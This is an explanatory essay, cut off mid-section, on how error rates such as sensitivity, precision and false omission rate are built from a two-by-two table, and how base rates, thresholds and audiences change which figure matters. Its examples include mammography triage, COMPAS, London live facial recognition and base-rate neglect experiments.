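# Which error statistics an AI system should report about itself, and to whom

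## The counts from which error rates are made

Error statistics describe how often, and in what way, a system that judges cases gets them wrong. An AI system may flag a scan as suspicious or clear it as normal, predict an outcome, or answer a question. Some of its outputs will be wrong, and the people who use it or are responsible for it need to know roughly how many. A system can do well on one error statistic and badly on another, so someone has to choose which ones it should report about itself, and to which readers. Many of the worked examples come from medicine, where a biopsy or a year of follow-up usually shows what the right answer was.

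In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) used Mirai, an open-source deep-learning model, to assign risk scores to 114,229 screening mammograms from one institution. They then simulated a policy in which low-risk exams, those scoring 0.20 or less, would skip the radiologist and the rest would go to one as usual. Under this policy, 85,220 exams would skip the radiologist, including 223 with cancer, and 29,009 would go to one, including 641 with cancer.

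A hospital could truthfully announce either that this system misses 26% of cancers or that only 0.26% of the exams it clears have cancer. Both figures come from the same 223 misses, divided by the 864 cancers in the whole set for the first figure and by the 85,220 cleared exams for the second. The second figure is about a hundred times smaller because there are about a hundred times as many cleared exams as cancers.

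### The two-by-two table

Four counts are enough to calculate every rate of this kind. They fit in a table with the system's decision down the side and the truth along the top. "Flagged" means that the exam's score was above a set value, called the threshold, and that a radiologist would read the exam.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score above 0.20) | 641 | 28,368 | 29,009 |
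| Cleared (score 0.20 or below) | 223 | 84,997 | 85,220 |
| Total | 864 | 113,365 | 114,229 |

The columns, and therefore every rate below, depend on a definition of the truth, which Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, calls the reference standard. In the mammogram data, an exam counts as cancer if a tissue sample confirmed the disease within twelve months, and as no cancer if at least twelve months of follow-up brought no diagnosis. A tumour that doctors found in month fourteen is therefore counted in the right-hand column, as no cancer.

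The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that truly have the condition. Here it is 864 of 114,229, or 0.76%.

| Rate | Of which cases? | What share? | Division | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Those with cancer | Flagged | 641 / 864 | 74% |
| Specificity | Those without cancer | Cleared | 84,997 / 113,365 | 75% |
| False positive rate | Those without cancer | Flagged | 28,368 / 113,365 | 25% |
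| Precision (positive predictive value) | Those flagged | Have cancer | 641 / 29,009 | 2.2% |
| False discovery rate | Those flagged | Do not have cancer | 28,368 / 29,009 | 97.8% |
| False omission rate | Those cleared | Have cancer | 223 / 85,220 | 0.26% |
| Accuracy | All | Flagged with cancer, or cleared without it | (641 + 84,997) / 114,229 | 75% |

Some of these statistics give the same information in different forms. The false positive rate is one minus specificity, and the false discovery rate is one minus precision. The negative predictive value is one minus the false omission rate, which is 99.74% here.

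The rates differ in their denominators. Sensitivity, specificity and the false positive rate divide by a column total, so they start from people whose true condition is already known. Precision, the false discovery rate and the false omission rate divide by a row total, so they start from what the system did. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that when the system classifies a patient, the row is known but the column is not, because nobody yet knows the outcome. They therefore regard precision and the negative predictive value as more clinically relevant than sensitivity and specificity.

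Trevethan finds that people often mistake sensitivity for precision and specificity for negative predictive value, and traces the mistake to a familiar error in logic. A dog probably has four legs, but an animal with four legs is probably not a dog. Similarly, most exams with cancer are flagged here, but very few flagged exams have cancer. Readers also can't work out one figure from the other by instinct. One published test for shoulder pain in Trevethan's table has a sensitivity of 96% but a precision of 15%.

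The false positive rate and the false discovery rate may be the easiest pair to confuse, because their names sound alike and both have the same numerator, the 28,368 false alarms. Nearly 98% of the system's flags are wrong, but a listener told that it has a "false positive rate of 25%" could easily suppose that a quarter of them are.

The 98% can also mislead, because a flag in this simulation means only that a radiologist should look at the exam, which ordinarily happens to every mammogram. Radiologists would find cancer about three times as often in the flagged exams as in the unsorted ones (2.2% against 0.76%), so the sorting is useful even though almost every flag is a false alarm. The 0.26% sounds tiny partly because cancer is rare in any set of screening mammograms. If the hospital had picked the 85,220 exams at random, about 645 of them would have had cancer, a false omission rate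 of 0.76%. Mirai's 223 is considerably better, but the improvement is much less dramatic than "99.74% of all-clears are right" suggests.

A rate with a familiar name can have an unfamiliar denominator. Moshina and colleagues tested a commercial system on 30,724 exams from Norway's screening programme. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, report that sending only its high-risk exams on to a radiologist could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. That denominator leaves out interval cancers, which come to light between screenings after readers passed a mammogram as normal. The same restriction would lower Mirai's miss rate from 26% to 20% with no change in the system, because radiologists had caught 716 of the 864 cancers at screening and the simulated policy cleared 141 of those 716.

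### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, can be high even if the system never finds a cancer. Mirai's accuracy on the mammograms is 75%. A rule that cleared everyone would be wrong about the 864 exams with cancer and right about the other 113,365, for an accuracy of 99.2%.

In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of three months of tornado forecasts for eighteen districts of the United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reports that 96.6% of the 2,803 forecasts were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who wrote "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Gilbert objected that Finley gave equal credit for predicting a tornado and for predicting none, although the second was much easier because tornadoes were rare. Finley had forecast 28 of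 the 51 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms, which is a sensitivity of 55% and a precision of 28%. These two figures show that he had some skill at predicting tornadoes, even though his accuracy was lower than if he had never forecast one.

Accuracy can mislead even when a condition is common, because it also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Van Calster and colleagues examine a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Almost half of their 894 patients (49%) had a malignant tumour, so calling every tumour benign would be right about half the time, and the model's accuracy of 79% looks respectable by comparison. But the usual threshold for advanced surgery is a 10% chance of malignancy. A surgeon who uses it accepts up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. The model's estimates were also too low for these patients.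 When the researchers corrected them, sensitivity rose and specificity fell, as a surgeon with those priorities would want, and the model did no worse on a measure that uses the nine-to-one weighting. But its accuracy dropped markedly, so someone choosing by accuracy would have picked the uncorrected version, even though its estimates were too low.

The choice of denominator also matters for systems that answer questions, because they can decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models, both now superseded, on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first model answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The second answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer about half. The first was therefore slightly more accurate as a share of all questions asked, but as a share of questions attempted,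 the second was right 46% of the time and the first 24%. A person reading an answer is in the same position as a woman with a flagged mammogram. The system has already given a result, so the useful denominator is the number of questions it answered.

### Measured rates and stated confidence

All the figures so far describe a batch of past cases. A developer or a hospital runs the system on cases with known outcomes, fills in the four cells and does the division. The system can display the result but did not calculate it. The figure is the same for every exam in the same row of the table, so a mammogram that scored 0.21 and one that scored 0.90 both get the 2.2%.

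Per-case confidence is the probability a system assigns to its answer on one case being right, or to that case having the condition. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the cases given 80% confidence turn out as stated. Per-case confidence can distinguish the 0.21 case from the 0.90 case, which a measured rate cannot do, because the system generates a new number for each case. That number can be wrong, and the only way to find out is to check it against outcomes.

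Mirai's one-year risk scores are easy to mistake for probabilities. They run from 0 to 1, so 0.20 looks like a 20% chance of cancer. If it were, at least 5,800 of the 29,009 exams scoring above 0.20 would have had cancer, but only 641 did. The scores are useful for ranking exams, but they should not be read as probabilities. Other products use different scales. In *Is a score enough?*, Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) mention one mammography program that scores from 1 to 10 and another that gives percentages. They argue that all a radiologist can learn about cancer risk from a score alone is that higher is worse. They want the score to come with error rates that the hospital has measured on its own past patients.

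*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a related complaint that Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, made at a radiology conference. Bahl said that standard mammography tools give a malignancy score but no information on how reliable it is. Bahl's group has tested a system that sorts its own outputs into three zones: reliable positives, reliable negatives, and uncertain cases where radiologists should go by their own reading. Like a confidence figure, the zones give guidance on each case, but as advice instead of a number.

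Developers often publish neither kind of figure. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the public summaries for 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023. Sensitivity appeared in 24.0% of them, specificity in 22.0%, precision in 6.2%, negative predictive value in 5.2% and accuracy in 4.8%. These shares probably understate how often makers of disease-flagging software report such figures, because the list includes whole scanners, for which sensitivity may mean little. That would not explain why sensitivity appeared about four times as often as precision. Reporting was still incomplete in 2024. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, fewer than a fifth of the 168 AI devices authorized that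 year came with complete figures for sensitivity and specificity.

### Three audiences and their decisions

The figure a person needs depends on what they have to decide. Laypeople mostly decide about their own case, without the training to check the system's work. A woman whose mammogram the system has cleared must decide whether to ask for another test. Someone who asks a chatbot a question must decide whether to act on the answer.

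Experts also take cases one at a time, but they have evidence of their own. To decide whether to call the woman back, the radiologist has to weigh the AI's flag against what they see in the image. The radiologist can err by following the AI when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance).

Overseers, who are responsible for a system across many cases, may be regulators, auditors, purchasers, hospital managers or a developer's safety team. They decide whether anyone should use the system, for which patients and at what threshold. The mammogram simulation is mainly for them. At a threshold of 0.20, a hospital's radiologists would have 85,220 fewer exams to read, but 223 cancers would be in the exams they didn't read. Bernstein and colleagues also calculate corrected false omission rates that leave out the cancers radiologists would have missed anyway. They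 offer the numbers as an illustration, from old records at a single site, and don't recommend a threshold. They think each practice would have to run the system on its own records and decide how many missed cancers it could accept for the time saved.

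## How base rates and thresholds change the figures

Precision and the false omission rate depend on the share of patients who have the condition, so a system's flags may be right far more often in one hospital than in another, even if it behaves identically in both. Mirai's precision of 2.2% comes from a set in which fewer than one exam in a hundred had cancer, and would be different in a clinic that sees women with lumps.

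### Calculating precision from the base rate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a system's precision at any base rate. The two-by-two table shows where the formula comes from. The share of all people who have the condition and get a flag is the base rate times the sensitivity. The share who get a flag without having the condition is one minus the base rate, times the false positive rate. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

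precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

The same steps for people the system clears give the false omission rate:

false omission rate = [base rate × (1 − sensitivity)] ÷ [base rate × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × specificity]

For the mammograms, 0.0076 × 0.742 is about 0.0056, and 0.9924 × 0.250 is about 0.248. Dividing 0.0056 by the sum of the two gives 2.2%, the same as the direct count. The next table keeps Mirai's sensitivity at 74% and specificity at 75%, and changes only the base rate in an imaginary batch of 100,000 exams.

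| Base rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Missed cancers | Correct all-clears | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76% | 561 | 24,834 | 2.2% | 195 | 74,410 | 0.26% |
| 10% | 7,419 | 22,521 | 25% | 2,581 | 67,479 | 3.7% |
| 50% | 37,095 | 12,512 | 75% | 12,905 | 37,488 | 26% |

The second row has almost the same number of false alarms as the first, but thirteen times as many cancers to find. As the base rate rises, flags are more likely to be correct and all-clears are less likely to be. A developer who tested Mirai on equal numbers of exams with and without cancer could truthfully report a precision of 75%. A screening programme that bought it on that basis would find that 98% of the flags were false alarms, a difference few people can calculate unaided.

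The rule is simpler in odds. A flag multiplies the odds of cancer by the ratio of sensitivity to the false positive rate, which is about 3 for Mirai. It raises the odds from 1:131 to 1:44 in the screening set and from 1:1 to 3:1 in the half-and-half set, so it is equally strong evidence in both.

When a condition is rare, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. If Mirai caught every cancer in the screening set and raised the same number of false alarms, its precision would rise only from 2.2% to 3.0%. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 25% to under 0.6% for half its flags to be right at its present sensitivity.

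### Moving the threshold

A hospital has little control over its base rate, but it can often change the threshold. If it raised Mirai's threshold from 0.20 to 0.30, exams that scored between the two values would move from the flagged row to the cleared row, and none would move the other way. Sensitivity would therefore fall or stay the same, and specificity would rise or stay the same.

Raising the threshold moves borderline exams from the flagged row to the cleared row. If the scores rank exams well, cancer is less common among these exams than among those still flagged, and more common than among those already cleared, so precision and the false omission rate both rise. Precision equals the base rate of 0.76% at the lowest possible threshold, where the system flags everyone, and the false omission rate equals the base rate at the highest, where the system clears everyone.

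Moving the threshold by a few points can greatly change the false alert rate. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a test of software that compares faces in a street-camera feed with a police watchlist. The laboratory used video of 401 volunteers who had walked past police cameras in London. At a threshold of 55 and with a watchlist of 18,000 faces, the software recognised people on the list 89% of the time and raised a false alert for about one in 5,700 passers-by who were not on it. At 50, the false alert rate for the worst-affected demographic group was above one in 1,000. At 61 and higher, there were no false alerts.

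A vendor could advertise the zero, but a buyer would also need to know how many wanted people the software recognises at 61. The one-in-5,700 figure is uncertain because it rests on false alerts for just three volunteers. Those alerts occurred with a watchlist of 180,000, and the laboratory scaled the result down to the smaller list. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

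### Which rates carry over to new populations

The usual argument for publishing sensitivity and specificity is that they do not depend on the base rate. Sensitivity describes only people who have the condition, so doubling their number leaves it unchanged as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. A hospital can combine the published figures with its own base rate to estimate the precision it will get.

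*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 45 studies of AI that looks for bleeding in and around the brain on CT scans. Commercial systems had an average sensitivity of 89.9% and specificity of 95.1%, and research algorithms did slightly worse on both. The researchers then calculated precision for settings with different base rates. Among unselected emergency patients, precision was between 49.6% and 60.8%, so four or five alerts in ten would be false. Among high-risk trauma patients, where they put the base rate at 35 to 37%, it reached 89.1%.

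Alhasan and colleagues conclude that in the high-risk group doctors could begin urgent steps, such as reversing a blood thinner, while they wait for the radiologist. They advise against basing treatment on the alert alone in the low-risk group. All-clears, by contrast, are less reliable when risk is higher. Fewer than 2% are wrong in a typical emergency department, but up to 7.7% are wrong in the least favourable setting they considered.

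Even a precision of 50 or 60% may be tolerable if the volume is small. An emergency department that scans 50 heads a day, with bleeding in 15% of them, would get about three false alerts a day from the research algorithms and two from the commercial systems.

All these precision figures are calculations that assume sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one setting to the next. Trevethan warns against treating either as a fixed attribute of a test. In the brain-bleed results, for example, research algorithms found 90.9% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only 74.9% of epidural bleeds, which collect between the skull and the brain's outer covering. If nine in ten of a hospital's bleeds were of the first type and one in ten of the second, the overall sensitivity would be 89%. With equal numbers of each, the same algorithm's sensitivity would be 83%. Specificity can fall in the same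 way if more of the patients without bleeds have scans that look like bleeds. Medical researchers call this dependence on the mix of patients the spectrum effect.

The setting can affect the recognition rate even when the people are similar. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the software's recognition rate for volunteers ranged from 84% on Oxford Street on one July day to 93% at Piccadilly Circus on another.

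Alhasan and colleagues also find that commercial systems for detecting brain bleeds perform worse in hospitals than in validation studies, with sensitivity 7.7 percentage points lower and specificity 3.2 points lower. They compared different studies, not the same system in both settings, so some of the gap may come from differences between the systems. If a system with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity in validation performed equally well in a hospital where 8% of scans show a bleed, its precision would be 73%. With both drops, it would be about 55%. Nearly all of that difference comes from the smaller drop, in specificity, because specificity applies to the 92% of scans that show no bleed.

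Sensitivity and specificity are therefore a better starting point than precision measured elsewhere, but only if the developer also reports how many of the tested patients had the condition, how severe it was, and what the others had instead. A hospital can use the two rates for a first estimate before it has results of its own.

### The people behind each rate

People need different error rates depending on their situation. A healthy woman about to have a mammogram may want to know how likely the system is to flag her wrongly, which is the false positive rate. A radiologist reading a flagged exam wants to know how likely the flag is to be right, which is precision. For a woman who has cancer, the miss rate (one minus sensitivity) matters most, although she cannot know this beforehand. Someone who has just received an all-clear needs the false omission rate, which is the probability that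 an all-clear is wrong.

These people can reach opposite verdicts on the same system without any of them making a mistake. The best-known case is a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to score defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica reported on its scores for several thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They treated a score of 5 or more as a flag, and counted a defendant as a reoffender if the police charged them with a new crime within two years.

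| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False omission rate | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica focused on the second and third rows. Among people who were not charged again, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants, so the Black defendants were almost twice as likely to have been flagged. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants had received low scores more often than Black defendants. The reporters concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

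Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, responded by citing the fourth row. In *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016), its researchers Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan argued that a judge who sees a high score needs to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that this likelihood was about the same for both races, so the tool treated them equally by that standard.

Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that the four quantities in the dispute are tied together:

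false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule, rearranged. Suppose that COMPAS had a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 40% for both races. The last two factors would be the same for everyone, but the first would be 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white ones, so the false positive rates would have to be 42% and 26%. Improving how the tool weighs evidence could remove that gap only if it also changed precision or the miss rate.

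The proof that two groups with different base rates cannot match on everything takes only a few more steps. Imagine that a system has the same false positive rate and the same miss rate in both. A flag then multiplies the odds by the same amount in each group. Since the odds started out different, they end up different, and so precision differs. The exception is a false positive rate of zero, because then every flag is right in both groups. For all-clears, the multiplier is the miss rate divided by specificity, and by the same reasoning the false omission rates differ unless the miss rate is zero. A system that matches on all four rates therefore makes no false alarms and misses nobody. (Mathematically there is one other solution, a system that is wrong about everyone.)

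Some gap in false positive rates was unavoidable if precision and miss rates were to be equal. But the miss rates were not equal, and the actual gap was 21 points instead of the 16 in the example, so the result does not clear COMPAS. A court could narrow the gap by requiring a higher score before flagging a Black defendant. Precision for Black defendants would then probably rise further above that for white defendants, and two people with the same score could get different labels because of their race. The identity cannot settle whether that is acceptable. Someone who thinks innocent people of either race should run the same risk of a wrongful flag might accept it, but someone who thinks a score should mean the same thing for everyone would not.

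The base rates are also open to dispute, because ProPublica and Northpointe both measured new charges rather than new crimes. If the police are more likely to catch or charge a Black person for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and the tool's measured precision for Black defendants is too high.

When two groups have the same base rate, base rates can't excuse differences in their error rates. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) describes a hypothetical insurer whose system looks for fraudulent claims. A third of men's claims and a third of women's claims are fraudulent. The system passes 79% of men's honest claims but only 57% of women's, and its flags are right 54% of the time for men and 25% for women. The system is worse for women on every rate. Because the base rates are equal, the insurer doesn't have to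 trade one rate against another and could in principle fix all of them together.

### False alerts per face and per alert

Police in Britain use live facial recognition to look for wanted people in the street, where the base rate is far lower than in breast screening. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) defines the false alert rate as the number of people wrongly matched divided by everyone who passes the camera. Almost nobody who passes is on the watchlist, so this is nearly the same as the false positive rate. Dividing the same false alerts by the total number of alerts gives the false discovery rate.

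London's Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests using live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The force gave its false alert rate as 0.0003% of more than three million faces. A briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, repeats that percentage and adds that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts were true. The ten false alerts make up 0.48% of all alerts, which is still low but well over a thousand times the force's figure.

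The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) has more recent figures, covering every deployment from 6 January to 16 October 2026. The log gives no totals, but its rows add up to 2,878 alerts, 17 confirmed false alerts and about 4.65 million faces.

| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.48% |
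| Metropolitan Police, January–October 2026 | About 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.59% |

The log lists about 50 further alerts as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of those were mistakes, only 2.3% of alerts would be false, so an officer who receives one would still have good reason to take it seriously. A passer-by who is not wanted has about one chance in 270,000 of setting off a confirmed false alert. Both figures reflect well on the police, and publishing the second would do them little harm.

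The per-face false alert rate is a poor safeguard by itself, however. The College of Policing advises that it should be 0.1% or less in most situations. On 4.65 million faces, that would allow 4,650 false alerts. If those were added to the 2,861 alerts in the log that were not confirmed as false, more than 60% of all alerts would be wrong, and the force would still be within the guideline.

Neither figure covers wanted people who walk past unnoticed, because nobody knows who they were. The College of Policing says a force can measure misses only by adding known people, such as its own staff, to a watchlist and sending them past the cameras.

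The choice of denominator also affects whether the errors look discriminatory. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people, and that the force said this imbalance was not statistically significant. By a standard test, eight out of ten is compatible with chance only if Black people made up roughly 45% or more of the comparison group. That group could be everyone who passed the cameras or everyone who set off an alert, and the test result may well depend on which is used.

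A trial at London railway stations shows how much the false alert rate per face can differ from the rate per alert. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against the technology, reports that the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces by June, with one false alert and no correct ones. The false alert rate was therefore 0.0003% per face, the same rate that the Metropolitan Police advertised, but 100% per alert. A percentage based on one alert is not very informative, but the lack of any correct alert in 330,000 faces is more so. Either hardly anyone on the watchlist passed the cameras, or the system missed those who did. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by the end of the trial the police had scanned more than 500,000 faces and made no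 arrests directly from the technology. There was still only one false match, so the false alert rate per face had improved.

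## Base-rate neglect and ways to reduce it

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common a condition is when judging what a positive or negative result means. To work out how often a system's flags are right, people need the base rate as well as the system's error rates. If a developer publishes only sensitivity and specificity, readers must do this calculation themselves, and experiments since the early 1970s suggest that most will get it wrong.

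### The classic experiments

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written short personality sketches of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five sketches, supposedly chosen at random, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One sketch described Jack, a careful, conservative man of 45 who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

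The odds of picking an engineer at random are 70 to 30 in one group and 30 to 70 in the other, so they differ by a factor of about 5.4. Under Bayes' rule, the two groups' odds that a man is an engineer should differ by the same factor after reading his sketch, however informative it is. If people in the low-engineer group gave a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, people in the other group should have given him 84%. The actual averages over the five sketches were 50% and 55%, so the base rate had only a very small effect.

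The participants understood what the base rate meant. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man with no description, the two groups' median answers were 30% and 70%, which is correct. They also included a sketch of a man named Dick, who was 30, married, able and well liked, written to give no clue about his job. The median answer for Dick was 50% in both groups, so even an uninformative description led people to ignore a base rate they could use correctly without one.

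Kahneman and Tversky thought people neglect base rates because they judge probability by resemblance. In another experiment, 114 psychology graduate students read a description of Tom W., a tidy-minded student who liked corny puns and science fiction, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them. Their ranking almost matched a second group's ranking of how similar Tom was to a typical student in each field (a correlation of 0.97). More than 95% thought he was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although a third group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The graduate students also had little faith in the personality tests on which the description was based, which should have made them rely more on the base rates.

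In 1978 Casscells and colleagues gave a medical problem to 20 students, 20 interns and 20 attending physicians at four Harvard teaching hospitals. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, if you know nothing about their symptoms?

Of 1,000 people tested, one has the disease, and the test presumably finds it (the question doesn't state the test's sensitivity, so readers have to assume 100%). About 50 of the 999 healthy people, or 5%, also test positive. One of the 51 positive results is correct, so the answer is about 2%. According to NEJM's *"Numbers Traps" in Clinical Practice* (2011), 11 of the 60 got it right and 27 answered 95%.

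The 27 who answered 95% gave the test's specificity, so they probably read "5% of healthy people test positive" as "5% of positive results are wrong". But a correct calculation also gives 95% if half of the people tested have the disease, so some of them may have assumed even odds without noticing. The Casscells question can't distinguish between these two mistakes.

The Association for Psychological Science describes a problem from Eddy's *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (1982), which asked American physicians how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer, given a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 9.6%. The correct answer is just under 8%. Someone who assumed even odds of cancer before the test and calculated correctly would say 89%. About 95 in 100 physicians said roughly 75%, which is much closer to the sensitivity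 than to either figure. Eddy's sample was informal, but the mistake is common. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites earlier work in which clinicians often gave the sensitivity when asked for the precision, and answered correctly only about 10% of the time.

Manrai and colleagues repeated the Casscells question in 2014 with 61 students, doctors and other staff at one Boston hospital. Fourteen gave the correct answer, 2%, and 27 answered 95% (Greenspun, 2015, *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with math*). Only six of the 25 attending physicians were right, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. The share of correct answers was 23%, compared with 18% in 1978, but with samples this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

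A randomised trial with 1,361 physicians tested base-rate neglect more directly by varying the base rate. All of them read about a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The researchers told some that 1% of people had the disease, told others 2%, 10%, 25% or 95%, and gave the rest no figure. The right answer, the probability that a person who tests positive has the disease, is 50% at the lowest base rate and above 99.9% at the highest. In every group, including the one that couldn't work out the answer because it had no base rate, between 67% and 82% of the physicians chose an answer from 95% to 99.9%.

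Mistakes like these can do serious harm in practice. WGBH's *Doctors’ muddled statistical knowledge may harm patients* (2015) reports on an investigation of four companies that exaggerated the accuracy of the prenatal screening tests they sold. Some women who relied on those figures and on poor advice from their doctors aborted healthy fetuses after false positives.

### Natural frequencies

One way to reduce base-rate neglect is to state risks as natural frequencies, which are counts from one group of people. This does part of the calculation for the reader. In this form, Eddy's problem starts with 1,000 women, 10 of whom have breast cancer. Of those 10, 8 have a positive mammogram, as do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. The share of women with a positive mammogram who have cancer is therefore 8 out of 8 + 95, or 8 in 103.

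A reader given percentages has to notice that the 80% applies to a small group and the 9.6% to a much larger one, multiply each percentage by the size of its group, and then divide the true positives by all the positives. The counts already include the multiplication. The 95 false alarms are 9.6% of the 990 healthy women, so a reader who compares 8 with 95 has used the base rate without thinking about it.

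Counts help readers account for the base rate only if they all come from the same group. "80 of every 100 women with cancer test positive, and 96 of every 1,000 without it" just restates two percentages, which the reader still has to weight by the base rate.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage introduced natural frequencies to this debate in 1995. They found that people reached the exact Bayesian answer in about half of the problems presented that way. Cosmides and Tooby (1996) found an even larger effect. Three of 25 Stanford undergraduates answered the original Casscells question correctly, compared with 19 of 25 who read a version with counts. They thought the reason was evolutionary, because for most of human history people met risks as events they could count, never as percentages. They concluded that humans might be "good intuitive statisticians after all".

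Presenting problems as natural frequencies (counts) instead of probabilities now seems to help less than was once thought. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 comparisons from 30 papers. In the full version, published in 2017, an average of 4% of people solved the problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, so about three-quarters still got them wrong with the better format.

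Skill with numbers may explain part of the gap between Stanford's 76% and the average of 24%. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those already good with numbers, which is discouraging for their use with the general public. German researchers who looked at wrong answers also found that many students had undone the benefit by converting the counts back into probabilities, and then got stuck.

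The evolutionary explanation is also doubtful. McDowell and Jacobs found that counts had a smaller advantage when both versions came with a picture, and when both used a "short menu", which gives the combined figures directly (for example, that 0.8% of women have cancer and a positive mammogram, and that 10.3% have a positive mammogram). This suggests that much of the benefit of counts probably comes from sparing readers the multiplication. In *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, people who could arrange cards showing the information reasoned better without any training, whether the problem used probabilities or counts. The explanation matters less to a developer than the result, which is that readers do better when someone else has applied the base rate.

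### When people do use base rates

In 1996 the psychologist Jonathan Koehler argued that his colleagues had overstated the fallacy. He read the literature as showing that people almost always give base rates some weight, with the amount depending on the task. They give a base rate more weight when they have learned it from experience, when it is stated as a frequency, or when it seems relevant to the case. Even the engineer-lawyer study fits this account, because the five-point difference between the groups was small but statistically reliable. Kahneman and Tversky had themselves expected base rates to count for more in problems without strong stereotypes, such as guessing which students will win a fellowship.

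The engineer problem also depends on people believing that someone picked the sketches at random. When participants in Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), *Presentation and Content*, did the random drawing themselves, their estimates moved closer to Bayes' rule. Experience helps doctors too. Fifty family physicians and residents at a Toronto hospital estimated the precision of several tests, once from written figures and once after seeing simulated patients with their results. Their average error was 33 percentage points with the written figures and smaller after the simulated cases.

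Koehler and others also objected that the published base rate is often the wrong starting point for a particular person. Doctors seldom order a test for a patient they know nothing about. If a doctor orders one only when disease seems about as likely as not, a positive result in the Casscells problem does mean a 95% chance of disease. In the problem as written, nothing is known about the patient's symptoms, so 95% is still the wrong answer, but the habit of reading a positive result that way may serve doctors reasonably well in ordinary practice.

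It would serve the same doctor badly in a screening programme. Mirai scores every mammogram, and live facial recognition scans everyone who walks past, so most of the people checked have given no reason for suspicion. Learning from experience is also harder than in the experiments, where participants saw the true answer for each case. A radiologist can follow up the flagged exams and learn how few are cancer. But women with clear exams don't get biopsies, so the radiologist may not learn of a miss for a year or more, if ever.

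### Students and laypeople reading a classifier's errors

Training in machine learning does not reliably prevent the mistake. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (Mike and Hazzan, 2022) adapts the Casscells question for people on introductory machine-learning courses, including computer science students, schoolteachers and social scientists. In this version, an algorithm never misses a photo of a lion, but wrongly labels 5% of other animals as lions. One photo in 1,000 shows a lion. Participants were asked how likely it is that a photo shows a lion if the algorithm reports one.

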